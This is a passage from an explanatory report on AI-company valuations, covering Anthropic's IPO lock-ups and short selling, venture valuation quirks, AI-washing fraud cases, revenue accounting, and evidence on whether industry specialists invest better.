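| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
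| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
| After the results for 2026 | 1,700 million | 4.45 billion | 33% |

More shares become free to trade after each later set of results, until all of them are. Jack Selby, who runs the venture capital firm Copper Sky, warned that the end of insiders' lock-ups could contribute to a fall in the wider market, much as Ofek and Richardson believe happened in 2000.

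In the model in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006), a small float makes a bubble larger and trading heavier, and the price drops when a lock-up ends. Some facts about Anthropic fit this model. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, about three-quarters of the number on offer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that demand for AI shares far outstrips supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), although he has an interest in saying so because he plans to list his own company in 2027.

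Index funds may reduce the supply of shares further, because they buy every stock in an index regardless of price. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) gives one estimate that they could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. But index funds often lend out their shares, so their purchases could also make Anthropic easier to sell short.

The early price movements do not fit the float theory well, because changes in the number of shares on the market cannot explain such fast swings in both directions. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell below $83 within five days, during a wider sell-off in technology and three weeks before the first big release. The 34% rise followed when the December release was only two weeks away.

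Pessimists could also bet against Anthropic without waiting for insiders to sell. *ANTY (ANTY) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, from 24/7 Wall St., indicates that traders were doing so by 24 November, apparently through funds that track a single company's shares. Short selling then increased as the December release approached, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. If borrowing the shares is cheap, the price should already reflect the releases, so the borrowing fee would be better evidence than the size of the float. If the fee is high and the shares fall further than other AI shares on the release dates, a shortage of shares was probably holding the price up.

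### What Michael Burry's bet shows

Michael Burry became famous for betting against American subprime mortgages before they collapsed in 2007. His hedge fund later bet against Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the software company Palantir, but he closed the fund in 2025, before the bets became public in regulatory filings. Landoni and Wang quote his complaint that his "estimation of value" was "not in sync with the markets".

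Burry's case looks like an example of Shleifer and Vishny's argument, but a weaker one than Robertson's. There is no public sign that clients forced Burry to close, and a manager who disagrees with the market may be wrong. Landoni and Wang report that an index of semiconductor companies had fallen about 24% from its June highs by 19 October 2026. That fall does not settle whether he was right, because someone who bet against chipmakers in 2025 gains only if prices fall below their level when the bet was made.

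Burry also limited his losses by buying options, which let a sceptic survive being early, but only until they expire. News reports put his bet against Palantir at $912 million, the value of the shares it covered. He replied on X that he had spent $9.2 million on options to sell 5 million shares at $50 each in 2027. He could lose no more than that, however high the price went. But Palantir was trading at more than three times $50, so he needed a very large fall before the options expired.

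### AI giants are easy to sell short

Limits on short selling are a poor explanation for the prices of the largest listed AI companies, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Most of their shares can trade freely, and large funds that own them are willing to lend them. D'Avolio (2002), in *The Market for Borrowing Stock*, found that the average fee for borrowing American shares, weighted by value, was about 0.25% a year. At that rate, even if a correction took three years, the fees would only deter short sellers from betting against a pricing error of less than 1%.

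Sceptics have been using their freedom to short AI stocks. The number of shares sold short rose in 14 of 16 AI companies in early November 2026, including some whose share prices were rising, according to Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*.

Pessimists who already own the shares, as most large investment funds do, can sell them without borrowing anything. They may hold back because clients compare a fund's results with an index, so a manager who owns less Nvidia than the index does will fall behind whenever Nvidia does well. This is a milder version of the short seller's problem, and it can last for years. It might help explain why the fund managers in Bank of America's October 2026 survey held so much technology stock while many of them expected a bubble.

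If these large companies are overpriced, the reason is more likely to be fear of falling behind, hope of selling before the price falls, or a mistake that informed investors share. Most informed investors may instead think the price is about right.

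## How private AI companies are priced and what investors cannot see

A private company's reported value usually comes from its latest funding round, in which a few investors negotiate the price of new shares. The reported value can be far too high even if those investors paid a fair price. Outsiders can see little of what the company does or earns, so they have trouble telling when the reported value is too high.

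### How a funding round produces a valuation

Suppose a startup has 80 million shares and sells 20 million new ones at $10 each, raising $200 million. Multiplying all 100 million shares by $10 gives a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The pre-money valuation, which leaves out the new cash, is $800 million. OpenAI's round in March 2026 worked the same way. The Daily Upside reports a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and The Next Web reports that the company raised $122 billion, which gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

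This calculation treats every share as equally valuable, but new investors usually receive preferred shares, which have rights that founders' and employees' common shares lack. The most familiar is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can take back their original investment before common shareholders get anything. They can give up this right and take their percentage of the sale price instead, which pays better when the price is high.

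In this example, the startup has an even chance of selling for $1.5 billion or $100 million, and the new investors own 20%. The example leaves out the discount rate.

| | Sale at $1.5 billion | Sale at $100 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investors | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Older shareholders | $1,200 million | nothing | $600 million |
| Whole company | $1,500 million | $100 million | $800 million |

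The new investors paid $200 million for shares worth $200 million, so they did not overpay. But the older shares are worth only $7.50 each and the company is worth $800 million, so the post-money valuation overstates its value by 25%. Without the preference, the new investors would have received only $20 million in the bad case. Their shares would have been worth $8 each, and a post-money valuation based on that price would have been right. A company can therefore raise its post-money valuation by offering new investors better terms.

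Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated how far reported valuations overstated the worth of 135 American companies valued above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of share from legal filings and modelled how the classes would divide the money from a sale or stock market listing. They then calculated what the whole company must be worth if the newest shares were worth what investors had paid. Reported valuations were on average 48% too high, and 14 were more than 100% too high. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

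Some investors had much stronger protection than those in the example. The payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 in 2014, which implied a valuation of about $6 billion, and promised the buyers extra shares if it later listed at too low a price. It listed at $9 the next year and had to give those buyers shares worth about $93 million, at the other shareholders' expense.

Gornall and Strebulaev's average does not apply directly to the largest AI companies, because terms differ from company to company and protection against a bad outcome is worth most when a bad outcome is likely. Preferred shares also normally become common shares when a company lists, so Anthropic's share price since November 2026 should be free of this distortion. Employees of private companies are the most likely to be misled, because they may value their common shares at the price investors paid for preferred shares.

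### Why good companies may struggle to raise money

Founders know more about their companies than investors do. One might expect this information asymmetry to make investors pay too much, but Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that it can have the opposite effect. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car.)

Suppose startups are worth between $0 and $100 million to their founders, with every value equally likely. Investors could make any startup worth 50% more, so every startup ought to find a buyer. But investors cannot tell the startups apart. If they offer $100 million, all the founders accept, and the average startup is worth only $75 million to the investors. If they cut the offer to $75 million, the founders of the best startups refuse, and the average of the rest is worth about $56 million to the investors. Every cut drives away the best remaining startups, so investors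 would lose money on average at any price they offered.

Real markets rarely break down so completely. Still, investors who know they cannot judge a technology should bid low or stay away, which leaves good companies short of money. These investors overpay if they forget to ask why the founder is willing to sell at their price.

A good company can distinguish itself from bad ones with a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyses this kind of signal, which must cost a bad company more than a good one. For example, founders can keep most of their own wealth in the company, which is unattractive if they know it will fail.

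An AI company can signal that its system works by charging only for work that succeeds. Suppose each customer query costs 50 cents to handle, and the company charges $1 for each one its system resolves. A system that resolves 90% of queries earns an average of 40 cents per query, while one that resolves 20% loses 30 cents. But in a boom, a company with the worse system may be able to afford the loss. It would lose $3 million on ten million queries, far less than the $40 million investors might put in if its apparent success persuades them.

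### What is hard to check about an AI company

Investors can try a product themselves, but they learn little from a demonstration about how often it fails in ordinary use. Published test scores can also mislead them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average, even if the company that publishes it reports it accurately.

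A company's reported cost of serving users depends on which costs it counts. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, meaning the company kept 33 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of providing its products. Sacra estimates that running OpenAI's models cost $8.4 billion in 2025. The Information reported a margin of about 70% for October 2025, but that figure included only the cost of computing for paying customers. Both margins could be accurate, but an investor who saw only the higher one would form a very different view of the business.

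Customer retention is hard to measure in a fast-growing company, because most of its customers haven't had time to leave. If revenue has grown fivefold in a year, at least 80% of it is less than a year old. A company that loses 10% of its customers every month keeps only 28% of them after a year, but new customers can hide those departures for as long as growth lasts.

A company's technical lead may be impossible to verify, because it depends on what competitors have built but not yet released. A machine-learning specialist with full access could test the product, and an accountant could examine costs and renewals, but neither could say how long the lead would last.

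### When nobody checked

Theranos, a blood-testing company, is a well-known example of investors failing to check a company's claims. It raised more than $700 million by telling investors that its device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC, the device could perform only a few tests, and Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

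Some investors with relevant knowledge had stayed out of Theranos. Google's venture capital arm sent a member of its life-science team to take a Theranos test at a pharmacy, and what happened there made the firm doubt the company's claims. By contrast, a manager for the DeVos family, which invested $100 million, testified that her team had avoided probing too hard because it did not want to upset Holmes. The specialists had an advantage, but any investor could have taken the same test.

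Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, faces a similar accusation. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger told investors Nate's AI completed online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

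Nate's investors asked about automation. Prosecutors say Saniger lied to them, restricted access to the screen that displayed the automation rate, and called the data a trade secret. Investors could have insisted on seeing the rate without understanding neural networks, though a specialist might have realized sooner that keeping it secret made little sense.

The collapse of Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, is a weaker example of investors' technical ignorance than its reputation suggests. Investors had valued it at $1.5 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *How Microsoft-backed Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5B, collapsed*. Many news outlets reported that its AI was really people writing code, including The Express Tribune in *Microsoft-backed Builder.ai bankrupt after 'AI' powered by 700 Indian engineers*. But engineers who had worked there said this was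 untrue, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*.

The better-supported complaints are about sales. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that the company told lenders to expect $220 million of revenue in 2024 and later disclosed about $50 million. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* describes an allegation that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian company, exchanged similar bills for several years although neither supplied anything. VerSe denies this. If the allegation is true, an auditor would have helped investors more than an AI researcher would have.

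Regulators call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders. The Nate case, three months later, was the first of its kind under the Trump administration, according to Leiva (2025). Regulators do not pick their cases at random, so the number of cases does not show how common AI washing is.

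A company can also be overvalued without any dishonesty. A forecast of $220 million followed by a result of $50 million is not fraud if the people who made the forecast believed it. Humane, which made a wearable AI device, raised roughly $230 million before poor reviews and weak sales, and HP bought most of its assets for $116 million in 2025. Its investors could examine the product and still misjudged commercial demand for it.

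### What a new name did to share prices

Many buyers of internet shares in the late 1990s seem to have reacted to little more than a company's name. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, their shares earned an average abnormal return of about 74%. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and it did not fade in the following months.

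A new name can be real news if the company's strategy has changed too, but this does not explain the gains at companies that had little to do with the internet. It explains even less well what Cooper and different colleagues (2005) found after the crash, when companies that removed the internet from their names also gained, by about 64% over 60 days. Many of the companies in the first study were small, so its result is better evidence about investors in obscure shares than about the investors who set Microsoft's price.

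Announcements about AI have sometimes had a similar effect. Shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled on 26 January 2023, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company would use OpenAI's technology to help produce content. By the end of the year, the shares had fallen below their price before the report. News of a deal with Meta had also helped the shares that week, and a single case is weaker evidence than an average like the one Cooper and colleagues measured.

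### How honest revenue figures mislead

Two AI companies can make the same sale and report different revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI would record only $80 of revenue for some partner sales. Both keep $80, but an investor who values companies at 20 times revenue would value Anthropic's sale at $2,000 and OpenAI's at $1,600.

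Either method can be legitimate. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue by only about 6 to 10%.

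The effect on OpenAI was larger. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion. The actual figure was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The $70 billion figure counted partner sales in full because investors had wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. A source also told Reuters that the figure was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

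The $70 billion figure was reasonable to compare with Anthropic's revenue, but misleading to compare with OpenAI's own earlier revenue. Sacra puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion in July, so anyone who compared the two figures would have concluded that revenue had grown 75% in two months, when the like-for-like increase was 25%. That error is serious because OpenAI's price depends mainly on its growth, and avoiding it takes knowledge of accounting rather than an understanding of AI.

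Annualized revenue also assumes that a recent period, often one month, will repeat for a year, so the company has not actually earned that amount. According to Sacra, OpenAI's actual revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, equivalent to $26.8 billion a year. The annualized figure of $40 billion for July was about 50% higher. Such a gap is expected when a company is growing fast, but customers who pay by use can cut back at any time, and multiplying a good month by twelve hides that risk.

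Anthropic reportedly told investors that it had made an operating profit in the second quarter, but Mills reports that this figure left out the cost of paying staff in shares.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them chips or computing power. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, were among the main investors in OpenAI's 2026 round. A deal that Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025 shows how money can move between these companies and the developers they fund.

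1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Both would receive shares.
2. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.
3. Microsoft needs Nvidia's chips to supply that computing, so part of Anthropic's payments can go on to Nvidia.
4. Microsoft and Nvidia both record revenue from their sales, and still own the shares.

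Suppliers may be paying for their own sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion, ignoring tax and other expenses. But it has only exchanged chips that cost $3 billion for shares that may not be worth $10 billion. If stock market investors value the chipmaker at 30 times its profit and expect the sale to recur every year, they will add $210 billion to its market value.

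Such a deal can distort the customer's valuation too. A supplier that expects to make $7 billion on extra chip sales could pay $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion and still profit. As with a liquidation preference, the price of the new shares includes payment for a benefit that other shareholders do not get, but the post-money valuation applies that price to every share.

These arrangements can also spread losses. In the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent lent young telephone companies money to buy its products. When many of them failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

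The defence of these deals is that the suppliers deliver something real, unlike the alleged exchange of bills between Builder.ai and VerSe. Nvidia and Microsoft's combined investment could cover at most half of Anthropic's $30 billion commitment, so the rest had to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. A supplier that buys shares instead of lending also benefits if the customer's value rises. News reports put Anthropic's valuation in the deal at about $350 billion, and six months later investors were buying shares at a far higher valuation.

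Suppliers may also be unusually well-informed investors. Nvidia can see how much computing each developer orders and how well it uses that computing, so Nvidia's willingness to hold a customer's shares could be a useful signal to other investors. The signal is weaker when the investment also brings in orders, because Nvidia might then invest even if it had doubts about the customer.

### Are startups worse in a boom?

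Easy money could lead investors to back bad companies, or risky ones they would otherwise have been too cautious to fund. Both would produce more failures, but only the risky companies should also produce bigger successes. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) used this difference to test which happens, following 12,285 American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004.

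Startups first funded in busy periods failed more often. The chance of bankruptcy rose from 20% for those first funded in a quarter at the 25th percentile of activity to 35% for those first funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile. But among startups that reached the stock market, the same rise in activity was associated with a valuation $54 million higher on the day of listing. The listed companies from busier periods also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found the same pattern when they excluded the peak of the internet boom.

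Promising but risky technologies might attract a lot of money, which would produce this pattern even if the money itself had no effect. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but they get their money from many of the same pension funds and university endowments as venture funds. When buyout funds had raised more, venture investors funded more startups, and those startups showed the same mix of failures and large successes. This suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors more adventurous. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that during a boom, investors back the startups they would have backed anyway but also fund more radical ones.

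Bigger successes do not prove that the investments paid off. If the share of survivors falls from 80% to 65%, survivors have to be worth 23% more on average to make up for the additional failures. The extra $54 million is only about 17% of the average valuation at listing. This comparison is rough because most survivors never list, and it ignores the higher prices investors often pay for startups in a boom.

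Investors can also miss large gains by being too cautious. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recount that the venture firm Bessemer passed up a chance to invest in Google, while its competitor Sequoia turned a $12.5 million investment in the company into $4 billion. Bessemer had also turned down Intel and Apple. An investor can lose no more than the money put into a startup that fails, but rejecting one that succeeds can mean missing a gain hundreds of times larger. It may therefore be reasonable to accept a run of failures to avoid missing the next Google.

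The gains from taking more risk went mainly to experienced investors. Less experienced ones also backed more failures in busy periods, but their successes were not reliably bigger. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf lacked the data to calculate returns, though they suspect only experienced investors made money on these riskier bets. They counted a firm as experienced if it had made at least five investments in the previous two years, which measures practice in venture capital rather than knowledge of any technology.

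## What specialist knowledge adds to investment results

Researchers have studied people who worked in an industry, or trained in its science, before analysing or buying its companies. These people usually do better in their own field than outside it, but the advantage is small compared with the price swings of a technology boom.

### Analysts who used to work in the industry

*Before an Analyst Becomes an Analyst* (Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu, 2017) tested whether stock analysts forecast earnings better for industries they have worked in. It used 112,973 forecasts for 5,581 companies from 1983 to 2011. One of the careers it drew on was that of a Bear Stearns analyst who had spent seven years as director of strategic planning at the broadcaster CBS. He covered media companies such as Walt Disney and Comcast, but also the car-rental companies Hertz and Avis.

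Analysts who had once worked in the industry they covered forecast its earnings 3.6% more accurately than other analysts, according to Enterprising Investor's *A Little Industry Experience May Make You a Better Analyst* (2014). If a typical forecast misses by 10 cents a share, theirs would miss by about 9.6 cents. That gain is small, but it is larger than the 2.1% improvement from having nine years of forecasting experience instead of three. As little as one year in the industry was enough to produce it. When these analysts covered other industries, they did no better than people who had never worked outside finance.

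The difference in stock picks was larger. Bradley and colleagues report in LSE Business Review's *Thinking of becoming an equity analyst?* that former insiders' recommendations did about 4% a year better than those of analysts without experience in the industry.

Former insiders might succeed because of their friends in the industry rather than their understanding of it. In 2000, American regulators barred companies from giving important news to favoured analysts first, which should have made such friends less useful. The insiders' advantage did not shrink, so Bradley and colleagues think understanding matters more. But contacts still seem to help. In *Ties That Bind* (2019), the same three researchers found that analysts forecast more accurately when they had once worked alongside a company's executives.

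Showing that investors rely on this knowledge is harder, because an analyst may drop a company with poor prospects, and its share price may then fall for the same reason. Bradley and colleagues therefore looked at analysts who stopped covering companies because their brokerage house had closed, since a closing house drops good and bad companies alike, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Industry Experience* (2022). Share prices fell further, and information asymmetry grew more, when the lost analyst was a former insider. Losing an expert can therefore lower a sound company's share price, as Akerlof's argument about "lemons" would predict.

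Although the closures were close to random, analysts were not randomly assigned to companies. If former insiders tended to cover companies that outsiders found hard to understand, those companies might have suffered more from losing any analyst.

Scientific training has a similar effect. Wang, in *The importance of sell-side analysts’ specialised education in technical sectors*, studied 1,485 analysts who covered American chemical and drug companies between 2003 and 2021. The 370 with a degree in a subject such as chemistry or medicine forecast earnings 1.9% more accurately than the rest, and sales 0.9% more accurately. The effect on earnings forecasts was 61.5% larger at companies that spent heavily on research, which suggests that technical knowledge could also help analysts who cover AI developers. But the effect appeared only among analysts early in their careers, so those without such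 degrees probably learned enough on the job to catch up.

Earlier work in the industry made no significant difference in Wang's sample. Wang also gives the effect in Bradley and colleagues' study as 1.55%, not 3.6%. By either figure, former insiders' forecasts are about as good as outsiders'.

### Fund managers who invest in their old industry

Earnings forecasts matter to investors only if they lead to better returns. In *What They Did in their Previous Lives*, Cici, Gehde-Trapp and colleagues (2014) measured those returns. They identified 1,469 people who had run a diversified American share fund alone between 1996 and 2009, of whom only 130 had earlier careers in an identifiable industry outside finance. For each of these 130 managers, they compared returns on shares in the manager's old industry with returns on the manager's other shares. This helps separate industry knowledge from general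 ability, because a manager who is simply clever or hard-working should do well with both.

The table shows how far the old-industry shares pulled ahead, using two common ways to allow for risk.

| Time after the fund reported its holdings | Lead, allowing for four market-wide risk factors | Lead, compared with similar shares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 12 months | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
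| 24 months | 6.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 36 months | 6.4 points | 4.6 points |

Cici and colleagues checked the 12-month figures by giving each manager a false career history, with industries drawn at random, and repeating this 10,000 times. Fewer than 1% of the draws produced a lead as large as the real one. But the false histories still produced an average lead of 1.1 points on the first measure and 0.6 on the second, so experience itself may account for only about 3.6 points on the first and 2.7 on the second.

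The final version of the study, *The Investment Value of Fund Managers’ Experience outside the Financial Sector*, came out in 2018. Diepenbrock (2018), in *Second-career mutual fund managers can use their previous expertise well*, puts the advantage at about 5% a year, again only in the old industry. The draft concluded that managers did not favour the industry they came from, but the final version reports that they held more of it than other funds did.

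These leads roughly indicate how wrong prices were. If shares that insiders liked outperformed others by about 5 or 6 percentage points before the lead stopped growing, other investors had probably underpriced them by about that much. An average error of this size is too small to explain a share priced at twice its fundamental value. Errors may be larger in a new technology, because the managers' advantage was greater in industries where few analysts covered the companies, analysts disagreed, or prices depended heavily on future growth.

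The managers were also better at buying than at selling. Over the next year, shares they bought in their old industry beat their other purchases by 2.3 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for risk. Their sales in the old industry were not significantly better timed than their other sales. Managers often sell for tax reasons or because clients want their money back, so skill in selling is hard to detect. Even so, the study offers better evidence that specialists can find underpriced shares than that they can recognise overpriced ones, which is the skill needed to stop a bubble.

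There is some evidence that investors who had worked in an industry could judge how it would do as a whole. They tended to hold more stock in their old industry before a good year and less before a bad one, and they showed no such skill with other industries.

Clients gained little from the managers' industry experience. The managers kept only about 9% of their funds in their old industries, and the funds as a whole beat comparable ones by about 0.39 percentage points a year. Even among 227 single-manager funds that invest in one industry, only 33 had a manager who had worked in that industry.

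A fund manager can also acquire expertise by investing. *Learning By Doing* (Kempf et al., 2014) found that managers did better in industries where they already had investment experience than in other industries at the same time. An investor may therefore come to understand AI companies well enough without having built an AI model.

Expertise may be worth much less without investment skill. Cici and colleagues contrast their result with research by Døskeland and Hvide, who found that Norwegians investing their own money could not profit from knowledge of the industry they worked in. They bought familiar companies but did not pick better ones. An engineer who buys AI shares in her spare time is more like these Norwegians than like a professional fund manager.

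### Do specialist venture capitalists choose better?

Venture capitalists have more opportunity to use expertise because private companies publish little about themselves. *Specialization and Success* (Gompers, Kovner and Lerner, 2009) found that venture firms did better when their individual investors specialised in particular industries. Generalists seemed to invest in the wrong industries and to choose worse companies within any given industry.

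In a 2008 study of booms by David Scharfstein and three co-authors, the venture firms with the most experience in an industry increased their investments most when the stock market began to favour it, and their success rate did not appear to suffer. Specialists may therefore add to a boom because they see real opportunities in it.

Neither study measured technical knowledge, since a firm can specialise in software without employing anyone who has written software. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) examined the earlier careers of 16,425 American venture capitalists. Those who had founded or run a successful start-up later made about 35% more successful investments than average, while those who had founded or run an unsuccessful one made about 24% fewer. Investors who had been ordinary employees of start-ups showed no such difference.

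A failed founder may understand a technology as well as a successful one, so the gap between them probably reflects commercial judgement, useful contacts or luck. Technical background did help, though, as people who had worked at technology companies made more successful investments. Jackson and Strebulaev estimate that these people's investments earned $54 million more over a career than those of comparable investors, after allowing for stock market returns.

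These results are hard to interpret, partly because Jackson and Strebulaev could not tell whether investors had chosen better companies or helped them more. Fame also gives investors access to better deals. Venture capitalists who narrowly made Forbes's annual top 100 list had about 10% more success over the next few years than those who narrowly missed it, although being on the list could not have made them more knowledgeable. A well-known AI researcher might also get into the best funding rounds because of their fame.

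The definition of success causes another problem during a boom. Jackson and Strebulaev counted an investment as successful if the start-up listed on the stock market, sold for at least five times the money it had raised, or reached a valuation of $1 billion. An investment in an AI start-up therefore counts as a success once other investors will pay a high enough price, even if they are overpaying.

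Investors in venture funds may not benefit from the fund managers' backgrounds either. Jackson and Strebulaev found no link between those backgrounds and returns after fees. Skilled venture capitalists may keep the gains by charging higher fees, or the data on fund returns may be too poor to reveal a link.

### Start-ups that experts could and could not judge

An investor who chooses a start-up often goes on to advise it, so it is hard to tell whether good results come from the investor's judgement or advice. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020) avoided this problem in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* by having 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives rate 537 young ventures from short written summaries. The experts did not meet the founders, and the founders never saw the ratings.

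The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in other sectors. In an earlier draft, Scott and colleagues name consumer websites and business software among the sectors where the experts failed. They attribute the experts' success to ventures with documented intellectual capital, which gave the experts something concrete to assess. They also found that the experts, as a group, did not need scientific training or knowledge of the particular industry to predict which ventures would become commercially viable.

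An AI start-up that designs a new chip resembles the hardware ventures that experts could judge. One that sells an AI assistant to law firms looks more like business software, where success may depend on how customers behave. If the result carries over to AI companies, expertise should help more with the chip designer than with the legal assistant, and the expert need not be an AI researcher.

### Why these results may not apply to AI

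People who move from an industry into finance are not typical of that industry's workers. Fund companies may hire an engineer because he has already shown good judgement about companies in his industry. Comparing picks made by the same manager, as Cici and colleagues did, does not remove this selection effect. Sending an ordinary fund manager to work at an AI developer for a year might therefore achieve much less than the study's results suggest.

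Specialists may also overrate their own field. AI researchers have chosen careers in the technology, and many own shares in the companies that employed them. If they buy more AI shares than other investors do, the reason could be knowledge or enthusiasm, as with young fund managers in the dot-com years.

Most of these studies also test whether specialists can rank companies within an industry. A specialist might correctly prefer one AI developer to another while both cost twice what they are worth. The main exception is the evidence that fund managers could time investments in the industries where they used to work, but that evidence comes from industries with long histories. A former drug company employee knows which trials a new drug must pass, and the rules for those trials change slowly. Someone who left an AI developer two years ago may know methods that its competitors have since replaced.

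### What a few good years can prove

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness that invests according to his views on AI. If a fund like this earns high returns during a boom, that is weak evidence that AI expertise improves investment results.

Suppose a fund has $100 million from clients, borrows another $50 million and spends it all on a broad selection of AI shares. If those shares rise 40% in a year, the fund gains 60%, ignoring interest. It beats AI shares by 20 points because it borrowed, not because it chose companies well. It would also lose 60% if the shares fell 40%, so its results in a falling market, such as the slump in semiconductor shares between June and October 2026, would be better evidence of skill.

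Even with no borrowing, luck can hide skill for decades. Suppose a manager's skill adds 5 points a year to the return on AI shares, while luck typically moves the fund's result by 20 points in either direction. Over T years, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to 20/√T. For skill to be twice as large as luck, a common standard of proof,

5 = 2 × 20/√T,

which gives T = 64 years. If skill adds 10 points a year, 16 years are enough.

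A manager with no skill would beat AI shares by 30 percentage points or more about once every 15 years. Among 100 such managers, about seven would do so in any one year, and those are the ones investors are likely to hear about. Cici and colleagues could detect a smaller advantage because they combined the results of 130 managers over 14 years. OpenAI was founded only in 2015, so nobody who left it to run a fund can have a 14-year record.

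A forecaster can build a track record faster than a fund can, because one person can make dozens of forecasts a year. But if an expert makes 50 optimistic predictions about AI and progress is fast, most of them will come true together, so they count as far fewer than 50 independent tests. Researchers would also have to score predictions about capability separately from predictions about revenue, because revenue affects the share price more directly. The fairest comparison would be between experts' revenue forecasts and those made on the same day by investors who know little about AI.

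## What investors earned in earlier technology booms

Former AI researchers who run funds have short track records, but investors have bought shares in new technologies since the first railways. Those investors' results show how often booms ended badly and whether buyers who knew the industry did better. Histories of finance focus on the crashes, so the fairest place to start is with studies that chose their cases by a fixed rule, regardless of outcome.

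### After an industry's share prices double

Greenwood and colleagues looked for every American industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the stock market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Over an ordinary two-year period, an industry has about a 14% chance of a fall that large.

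Someone who bought shares in all 40 industries as soon as they qualified would have earned an average of 0% over two years, the same as the market. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average, and the other 19 gained 46%. Investors who sold because prices had already doubled missed large gains in some industries. Healthcare shares rose another 70% in the two years after they qualified in April 1978, and software shares, which qualified that August, rose another 128% in two years.

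The results get worse as the rise gets steeper.

| Minimum rise over two years | Cases | Share that crashed | Next two years, compared with cash | Next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +11 points | +3 points |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 0 points | +1 point |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | −10 points | 0 points |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −30 points | −14 points |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −28 points | −10 points |

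The market usually did badly after these booms too, so matching it was not much of an achievement. Cash beat both by about 10 percentage points, although with 40 cases that gap could be due to chance. The bottom two rows are based on even fewer cases, and many of the cases come from the same few booms.

Even investors who correctly expected a crash would have found it hard to time. On average, prices in the 21 industries that crashed rose another 30% after the industry qualified and took six months to peak. The computer hardware industry qualified in March 1999, and its shares more than doubled again before they fell.

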